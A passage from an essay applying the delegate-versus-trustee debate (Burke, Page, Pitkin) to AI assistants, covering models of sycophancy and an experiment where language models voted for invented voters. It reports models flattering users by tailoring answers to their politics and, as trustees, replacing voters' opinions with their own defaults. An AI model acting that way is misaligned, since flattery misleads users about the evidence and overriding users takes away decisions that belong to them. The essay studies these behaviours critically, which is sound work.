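Most real advisers are probably somewhere in between. If the adviser gives its honest view half the time and agrees with the user the other half, it says yes in 90 per cent of cases when the claim is true and in 60 per cent when it is false. A user who knows this should raise her confidence in the claim only to about 78 per cent after a yes. If the adviser says no, her confidence should drop to about 37 per cent, the same as after a no from the accurate adviser, because this adviser never says no to please her. But she will hear no only half as often. This is close to one of Egorov and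 Sonin's results. Sophisticated users can allow for the flattery, but they still learn less, because the answers depend less on the facts.

Users who do not allow for it can end up further apart. Add a second user who is only 30 per cent confident of the claim, so that the two begin 40 points apart. An honest adviser gives both the same answer and brings them to within about 27 points of each other. An adviser who always agrees sends one to 90 and the other to 10. In general, if the adviser simply agrees with the user in a share $s$ of cases and is honest in the rest, and both users take every answer as honest, the average gap between them afterwards is about

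$$0.27 + 0.53\,s$$

The gap exceeds the original 0.40 when $s$ is above roughly a quarter. Below that, the information in the adviser's honest answers outweighs the flattery, and the two users move closer together.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment that found this second pattern. Participants were given 30 decision tasks, asked which way they were leaning, and allowed to consult an AI model. In all 30 tasks, the model was significantly more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical. Yet on average it made people's choices less polarised, because its advice was also informative. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this benefit. Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic versions, which is reassuring about whether the market will reward sycophancy, though Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that people may worry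 about sycophancy in other kinds of tasks. The fuel tax is harder than most decisions in one respect, because a user never finds out from her own life whether she was right.

Egorov and Sonin separate what a user believes from what she would like to be true. In their model, flattery causes less distortion when a user's politics and beliefs agree, as in an echo chamber, and matters most when the two diverge. This is their least expected result, and it presumably holds because an adviser gains little by telling people what they already think. A user might, for example, vote for a party that wants fewer immigrants but have read enough to doubt that immigration lowers wages. Advice that leans towards her party would pull her away from her better information, and an assistant that knows how she votes but not what she has read could easily make this mistake. The model also predicts that better-informed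 users get more informative and less slanted advice, so those who know least would be served worst.

The same separation suggests a better way to audit assistants. Auditors usually cannot change the facts to see whether an assistant's answers change with them, but Egorov and Sonin show that varying users' stated preferences and stated beliefs independently can reveal how far the answers respond to the facts. Fu and colleagues come close to this design by testing political labels and stated opinions separately.

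If the danger is that users mistake flattery for information, telling them about the flattery should help. The American guidance that asks for neutral models makes an exception for partisan judgments that the user prompts or can easily see. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* similarly argues that companies should let users choose a political slant explicitly instead of quietly personalising their advice. A user who has chosen a conservative adviser can discount its support for lower immigration, much as readers of a party newspaper discount its views. She would still learn less from it than from an adviser that would tell her when she was wrong.

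## Following opinion or using judgment: the two arguments tested

An assistant that tells a user when she is wrong does roughly what Burke thought a member of parliament should do, and one that always agrees with her resembles the delegate Cruger promised to be. But Burke and Cruger were arguing about someone with a vote in parliament. Whether either argument applies to an assistant depends on its premises and on what the assistant is doing for its user.

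### The argument for following opinion

John Page's case for instructions in 1789 comes down to this:

1. A political decision belongs to the people.
2. Their representative makes it in their place.
3. So the representative should decide as they would.

The conclusion relies on a principle that people readily accept in private life. If a woman asks a friend to order for her while she parks the car, he should order what she likes to eat, even if he thinks something else would be better for her. Madison resisted the conclusion for legislators partly because one district cannot speak for the whole people, so the decision was never the district's alone. That objection is much weaker when someone acts for one person in her own affairs. The argument therefore suits a personal assistant better than a congressman, as long as the assistant is deciding in its user's place.

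An assistant that only answers a question isn't deciding for the user. A user who asks whether her country should raise the fuel tax still has to make up her mind after the reply, and if the government holds a referendum, she will be the one who votes. Her opinion belongs to her, as Page would have insisted, but nobody is forming it in her place, so Page's argument gives the assistant no reason to match her opinion.

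An assistant that always agrees makes a trusting user surer of her opinion without giving her any evidence. It therefore does not leave her opinion alone, though a defender of mirroring could say that agreeing interferes least, since arguing would meddle with something that belongs to her. She also asked a question, and people usually ask because the answer might be something they do not already think. People form opinions partly by trying them out on someone who could disagree, which a mirroring assistant only appears to let her do. An assistant can leave her opinion alone by not saying whether she is right.

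It is different if she openly asks for the best case against the tax. The text may be word for word what a mirroring assistant would have written unasked, but she will not mistake it for a second opinion, because she set the task.

### Following instructions on a task

The premise that the assistant decides in the user's place becomes more true as it does more for her. When it drafts a letter, it chooses which point comes first and what to concede, but she can change these choices when she reads it. An agent that negotiates with the council over land for a new road decides which offers to refuse. An agent that votes on her behalf, as in Lavi's proposal, makes the whole decision. To the extent that the assistant decides in her place, it should carry out her wishes, because otherwise somebody else is running her affairs.

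An assistant can decide as a user would without imitating her. Someone who asks for help with a letter because she writes badly wants a well-written letter that makes her points, and she leaves the wording to the assistant. Where her instructions don't cover something, the assistant has to work out what she would have told it to do.

On a more ambitious reading, the assistant would look past what she wants now. Fulay and colleagues mention the "extrapolated volition" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who asked in 2004 whether AI should follow the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to think. An assistant that did this would be the delegate of a hypothetical version of her, but in practice it would be a trustee, because it would have to use its own judgment to work out what that version of her wanted.

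Burke's main complaint about instructions was that electors issue them before they have heard the debate. Bristol's voters could not send new instructions whenever a colleague made a good point in the Commons, but an AI agent can ask its user for them within seconds. If the council makes an offer she had not thought of, such as a different strip of land instead of money, the agent can ask her before it replies. So one of the best reasons for letting a representative depart from his instructions mostly no longer applies when the user is within reach. It applies again if she stops answering, as many users might, judging by how few on Habermolt ever revised their agents' opinions.

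She can also delegate only what she has a right to do herself. She has no right to deceive her legislator, so she cannot authorize the assistant to put an invented statistic in a letter to him. An assistant that refuses to invent the figure but drafts the rest of the letter has followed her as far as Page's argument requires.

### The argument for using judgment

Burke's side needs more premises. A full version would be:

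1. Voters choose a representative for her judgment.
2. She knows more about the question than they do.
3. She hears the other side in debate before she decides.
4. She answers to them for the results.
5. So she should decide by her own judgment, even against their opinion.

Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, describes Burke's most familiar view of representation as elitist because it holds that ordinary people need guidance from a natural aristocracy. Few people would defend that premise today, and the argument above does not depend on it. But British MPs still invoked trustee ideas two centuries after Burke, when critics thought his premises had little relevance. David Judge, in *Representation in Westminster in the 1990s*, asked why. Part of his answer is that the ideas help MPs justify going against constituency opinion or party policy. Developers might also find them useful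 when users object to what an assistant tells them, which is a good reason to check whether the premises are true of assistants.

Some voters choose a candidate for her judgment, though many just vote for a party. Users mostly choose an assistant for reasons unrelated to its judgment about the fuel tax. A user can, however, deliberately make an assistant a trustee for herself, but not for anyone else. For instance, she might tell it to pick a savings account and move her money there without asking again. She has then chosen it for its judgment in a matter that belongs to her, and it may act on its own view of what is best within the limits she set.

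The premise about knowledge holds much better. An assistant can usually explain more about how a fuel tax works than the person asking. A member who learns something in committee cannot explain it to every constituent before the vote, so she has to act on it for them. An assistant, however, is already talking to the person who lacks the information and can tell them, so its knowledge is a reason to inform them but not to decide for them. It also knows less than they do about some things that matter, such as how they get to work and what they would give up for cleaner air.

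Debate is harder to compare. Models are trained on more arguments from each side of most disputes than any legislator will ever hear, but training ends before the conversation starts, and only the user can answer back. The assistant should revise its answer if she makes a point it had not considered, as Burke expected members of Parliament to do after a good speech, but not if she only repeats herself or mentions how she votes. Auditors could test this by checking whether the same argument changes an assistant's answer equally when a conservative or a liberal makes it.

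Burke lost his seat at Bristol over his judgment. A developer may lose subscribers over an assistant's personality, but will hardly ever lose them because the assistant's view of a tax turned out badly. If Achen and Bartels are right, elections are also poor at punishing bad judgment, so the premise that representatives answer for the results of their judgment is itself shaky.

### A right to decide and a duty to be honest

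Burke concluded both that a member may decide for his constituents against their wishes and that he must not give up his honest opinion to please them. The difference between these claims matters a great deal for assistants but seldom in parliament, because representatives who accept one usually accept the other.

Being better informed or more careful does not by itself give anyone the right to decide for people who disagree. That right requires a mandate. An assistant has none, so this part of Burke's conclusion fails for assistants, except in matters that a user has handed over.

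The duty not to give up an honest view doesn't depend on being elected. A patient who asks whether a lump looks serious relies on the doctor to say what he thinks. If he says what she hopes to hear instead, he misleads her, whether or not she chose him or can dismiss him. Similarly, a user who asks whether a fuel tax would reduce emissions relies on the assistant to give her the same answer it would give anyone else. If it adjusts the answer to her politics without telling her, she will have a false idea of the evidence.

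One objection is that an assistant has no honest view to give up. Whether language models believe anything is a hard question, but the duty does not depend on the answer. An assistant has a default position, and it misleads the user if it abandons that position because she would prefer another and lets her assume it had some other reason.

The duty also only forbids misreporting one's view and doesn't require anyone to volunteer it. For example, a doctor who never mentions her politics isn't deceiving her patients.

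Andrew Rehfeld gives a more detailed breakdown of what Burke combined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the terms "delegate" and "trustee" mix up three things: whether a lawmaker aims at the good of everyone or only of some, whether she relies on her own judgment or someone else's, and how responsive she is to sanctions. A lawmaker can resemble a delegate in one respect and a trustee in another. An assistant can too, since it might rely on its own judgment about the evidence and on the user's about what to do.

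### Models that voted as delegates and as trustees

The MIT experiment by Fulay and colleagues tested one such combination, a trustee that relies on its own judgment but aims only at the good of a single voter. The team had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models from 2024 then voted on behalf of each person on ten contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and on five that experts largely agree about, such as whether to allow genetically modified food. The team worded every policy in two opposite ways, so a consistent voter would say yes to one version and no to the other.

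As a delegate, a model simply predicted the vote, with prompts such as "Predict how this person would vote on the given issue." As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the policy passed and if it failed, in the short term and in the long term. If $w$ is the weight given to the long term, each outcome is worth

$$U = (1-w)\,u_{\text{short}} + w\,u_{\text{long}}$$

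and the vote goes to the outcome with the higher value. In another version, the model scored six successive five-year periods, which the team added up as

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^{t} u_t$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and a lower $\alpha$ makes later periods count for less. The team averaged the results over several wordings of each prompt.

Maria, an invented voter, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, a Claude model predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it scored passing the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. If the long term has weight $w$ and the short term $1 - w$, passing scores $55 + 15w$ and rejecting scores $75 - 25w$, so the trustee's vote changes from no to yes when $w$ exceeds one half.

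Margaret, another Republican, is in poor health and supports a daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. Acting as her trustee, it scored the pension 85 and 90, and having no pension 50 and 40. These scores favor the pension at every value of $w$, so the switch from no to yes did not come from giving the long term more weight.

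The trustee prompts changed the question. Margaret would vote on her beliefs about how the country should be run, but the prompts asked only what would be good for her. Iris Marion Young, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes interests, such as the material resources that affect someone's prospects in life, from opinions, which include principles and priorities. The trustee scored Margaret's interests and largely ignored her opinions. Brian Barry said a policy is in someone's interest if it increases her opportunities to get what she wants. Even on that definition, the answer depends on whether Margaret wants a secure income more than she wants a society in which people save for their own retirement.

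The team found each model's default position by asking it, without giving it a biography, whether the policy would benefit society as a whole. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies agreed with that default.

| Votes | As delegate | As trustee, weighted towards the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
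| All models, for Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| All models, for independents | 78% | 81% |
| All models, for Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| All models, for incomes under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| All models, for incomes over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The increase came entirely from Republicans and was partly offset by a small shift the other way in votes for Democrats. Support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent of delegate votes to 92 per cent of trustee votes.

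Fulay and colleagues interpret the shift as bias, in which a model asked what is best for a voter falls back on its own position. Part of the shift, though, might arise because people on low incomes would gain from a universal pension or free housing, and so agree with the default more often under a trustee. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the immigration result supports bias, since it is hard to see why nearly every voter would personally benefit from more immigration.

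Some of the trustee votes were also inconsistent. GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs 97 per cent of the time and to keep them low 100 per cent of the time. The team noticed that this model was unstable on tariffs and genetically modified food, and suspects it was not capable enough to produce reliable scores. GPT-4o was much more consistent on immigration, where it supported an increase in 98 per cent of its trustee votes and opposed a reduction in 93 per cent.

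Trustees were expected to make better decisions on questions where experts agree. Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rose by 17 points, but Claude Haiku's rose by only 4 and GPT-4o mini's fell. The published figures for individual statements imply a rise of about 4 points for GPT-4o. Across the models, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 per cent, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 per cent. Every model moved at least 10 points towards its default on contested policies, but only Claude Sonnet gained much on questions where experts agree.

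Both effects probably occur because the trustee models move towards their default positions. Those defaults almost always matched the expert consensus where one existed, so moving towards them improves a model's answers on those questions whether or not it reasons well about the voter. On contested policies, it replaces the voter's opinion with the model's.

The team acknowledges that it could not check whether the delegates predicted real people's votes or whether the trustees served anyone's interests, because a language model invented the voters. The voters and policies were all American, the models had to answer yes or no, and expert opinion can change. The conference version by Fulay and colleagues appeared in March 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Newer models may predict votes better or lean differently.

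The results are a reason for an agent that votes on a user's behalf to follow her opinion on contested policies. The agent can share what it knows without overruling her, even when experts agree and the results might seem to favour a trustee. Suppose she wants her council to stop adding fluoride to the water, and her agent has a vote on it. A trustee would vote to keep the fluoride. But the agent can show her the evidence beforehand and ask whether she still wants the fluoride removed. If she does, it should vote against fluoride. Fulay and colleagues do not go this far, but they think a system that uses a trustee's discretion should make that explicit to the user.

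### Which way default positions lean

When given no biography, all four models in the experiment took the usual American liberal side under both wordings on seven of the ten contested topics: abortion, healthcare, sex education, eating meat, immigration, pensions and housing for the homeless.

The answers on the other three topics were more mixed, and some hardly amounted to a position. Claude Sonnet rejected both raising the minimum wage and keeping it the same or lowering it. GPT-4o mini agreed both that race and gender should be allowed to count in hiring and that they should not. Even on the questions with expert consensus, Claude Sonnet rejected both the statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe and the statement that it should be banned. Rejecting both statements can be reasonable if the model objects to the wording, but a model whose answer reverses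 with the phrasing hardly has a view to report honestly. A developer that wants honest answers has to find out where its model's positions are stable.

More recent tests by Törnberg and Schimmel and by Barmettler found a similar lean, but they used questionnaires. In Timoneda's audit, assistants could decline to take a side, and most of them usually declined on abortion. Users of those assistants therefore see the lean less often than the questionnaires suggest, though it could still affect which arguments a balanced answer includes.

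### Persistent conflict

Pitkin thought that each side of the old dispute was partly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in her account, a representative must act independently, yet the people represented must in some sense be acting through him. There should therefore be "no serious persistent conflict" between the representative and the people. He should promote their interests while staying responsive to their wishes, and he needs a good reason, based on their interests, to go against those wishes. A member of a legislature can cast an unpopular vote and explain it, but she cannot ignore her district for a whole career.

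The rule is about acting in another person's name, so it applies directly to an agent that writes or votes for a user. If she keeps having to reverse what the agent did, it is failing her. For an assistant that only answers questions, the rule is at most an analogy. It is still a useful one, because the pattern of disagreement across many questions is better evidence of whether the assistant treats her fairly than a single answer that contradicts her.

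The MIT figures roughly illustrate that pattern. On contested policies, delegate votes for Republicans matched the models' default positions 19 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for Democrats. An assistant that stated its default on every such question would disagree with a typical Republican about four times in five, and with a typical Democrat less than one time in ten. Occasional disagreement might benefit any user, but persistent disagreement along party lines needs justification, and on these questions the assistant cannot appeal to an expert consensus.

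A user who rejects vaccination, fluoride and climate science would also find the assistant persistently at odds with her, but in her case it has a good reason each time, and she can check the evidence. Pitkin's rule distinguishes between the two users, whereas Burke would allow the conflict in both cases and Page would allow it in neither.

But the rule excludes flattery only because it also mentions people's interests, since a flatterer never conflicts with anyone. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that Pitkin never adequately specified how to identify those interests. Some political scientists have set this problem aside and studied expressed preferences instead, but replacing interests with preferences in the rule would remove the part that excludes flattery.

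It also leaves open who should give way. Representatives can end a conflict by changing their constituents' minds, as the state legislators in Broockman and Butler's experiment did with a short letter. An assistant that a user consults every day might change the user's mind without anyone intending it. A developer that counted only users' objections would then see fewer of them and conclude that things had improved.

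### Genetically modified food and immigration

A user who believes that genetically modified food is dangerous might ask an assistant whether it is safe to eat. The argument for following her opinion doesn't apply, because nobody gets to decide whether the food is safe. Honesty requires the assistant to tell her that major scientific reviews have found it safe. Fulay and colleagues cite the US National Academies and the World Health Organization on this point. Pitkin's rule allows the assistant to disagree with her because it has a good reason that concerns her interests, since she may be spending more on food for no benefit.

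If she then tells the assistant to order her groceries and leave out anything genetically modified, it should do so. What she eats is up to her, and the assistant is now acting in her place. It has already told her what the evidence is and does not need to repeat it every week. If she wants a letter asking her legislator for clearer labels, it can argue strongly from consumers' right to choose without claiming that the food is poisonous.

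Whether her country should cut immigration is also partly a factual question. The assistant should give her the same evidence about immigration's effect on wages, with the same uncertainty, as it would give someone on the other side. But she and an opponent could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about how much a low-paid worker's wages matter compared with a refugee's safety, or about whether a town has a claim to stay as it is.

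That weighing is hers to do, and she will do it, so the assistant has no decision to make as she would. It has no mandate to settle the matter for her, and knowing more does not help, because the remaining disagreement is not about information. If it gives a view, honesty requires it to give her opponent the same one. Pitkin's rule counts against giving its view on every such question, because with a left-leaning default it would keep disagreeing with her without any reason that did not assume the values in dispute. So the assistant may give a view on immigration, but none of the three arguments requires it to.

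### Declining to give a view

Representatives also sometimes decline to take a position. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi argues that representation includes absences as well as speech and votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses "silence" to mean withholding speech and "stoppage" to mean not using one's authority to determine an outcome. Representatives can advance constituents' interests in either way, for example when a party's members stay away to prevent a vote.

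A user loses very little when an assistant keeps its view of immigration to itself, but when an agent abstains from a vote it holds for her, she loses her say unless it warns her in time to vote herself. Declining therefore does much more harm when an agent votes for a user than when an assistant talks with her.

An assistant can also decline honestly by saying that it would rather not take sides on a question like this one, but it should not claim to have no leaning if its developer's tests have found one. It has to decline equally often whatever the user's politics, which Claude did not do on abortion in Timoneda's audit.

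The main danger is that a developer trying not to look partisan will extend the policy to facts. If the assistant declined to say whether genetically modified food is safe, the user would reasonably infer that scientists are divided. Political parties would also have an incentive to dispute inconvenient facts, because disputing them would stop assistants from stating them. Expert agreement is a better boundary than political agreement, but it changes over time, and Fulay and colleagues found it hard to identify issues that clearly fall on one side.

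A user may also complain that she is an adult who wants to know what the assistant would say and can decide for herself how much weight to give it. That would be a sufficient reply to a friend. But the case for declining does not depend on her being easily led, because the same lean, repeated to millions of people, could affect an election even if each gave it little weight. Fulay and colleagues also worry that a widespread move towards trustees would concentrate power in AI companies. If she presses, the assistant does not wrong her by giving its default position with its reasons and telling her that informed people disagree, but a developer still has good grounds for making that the exception.

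An assistant that declines to give a verdict can still challenge the user's opinion. Andrew Sabl, who wrote about the duties of different political offices, thought US senators should force a second look at proposals that are popular but perhaps unwise. An assistant can do something similar for one person's opinion without a senator's vote. It can ask a user who wants less immigration which kinds she would cut and who would do the work those immigrants do now. It can ask a user who wants more immigration where the newcomers would live and what she would say to a worker who expects to lose out.
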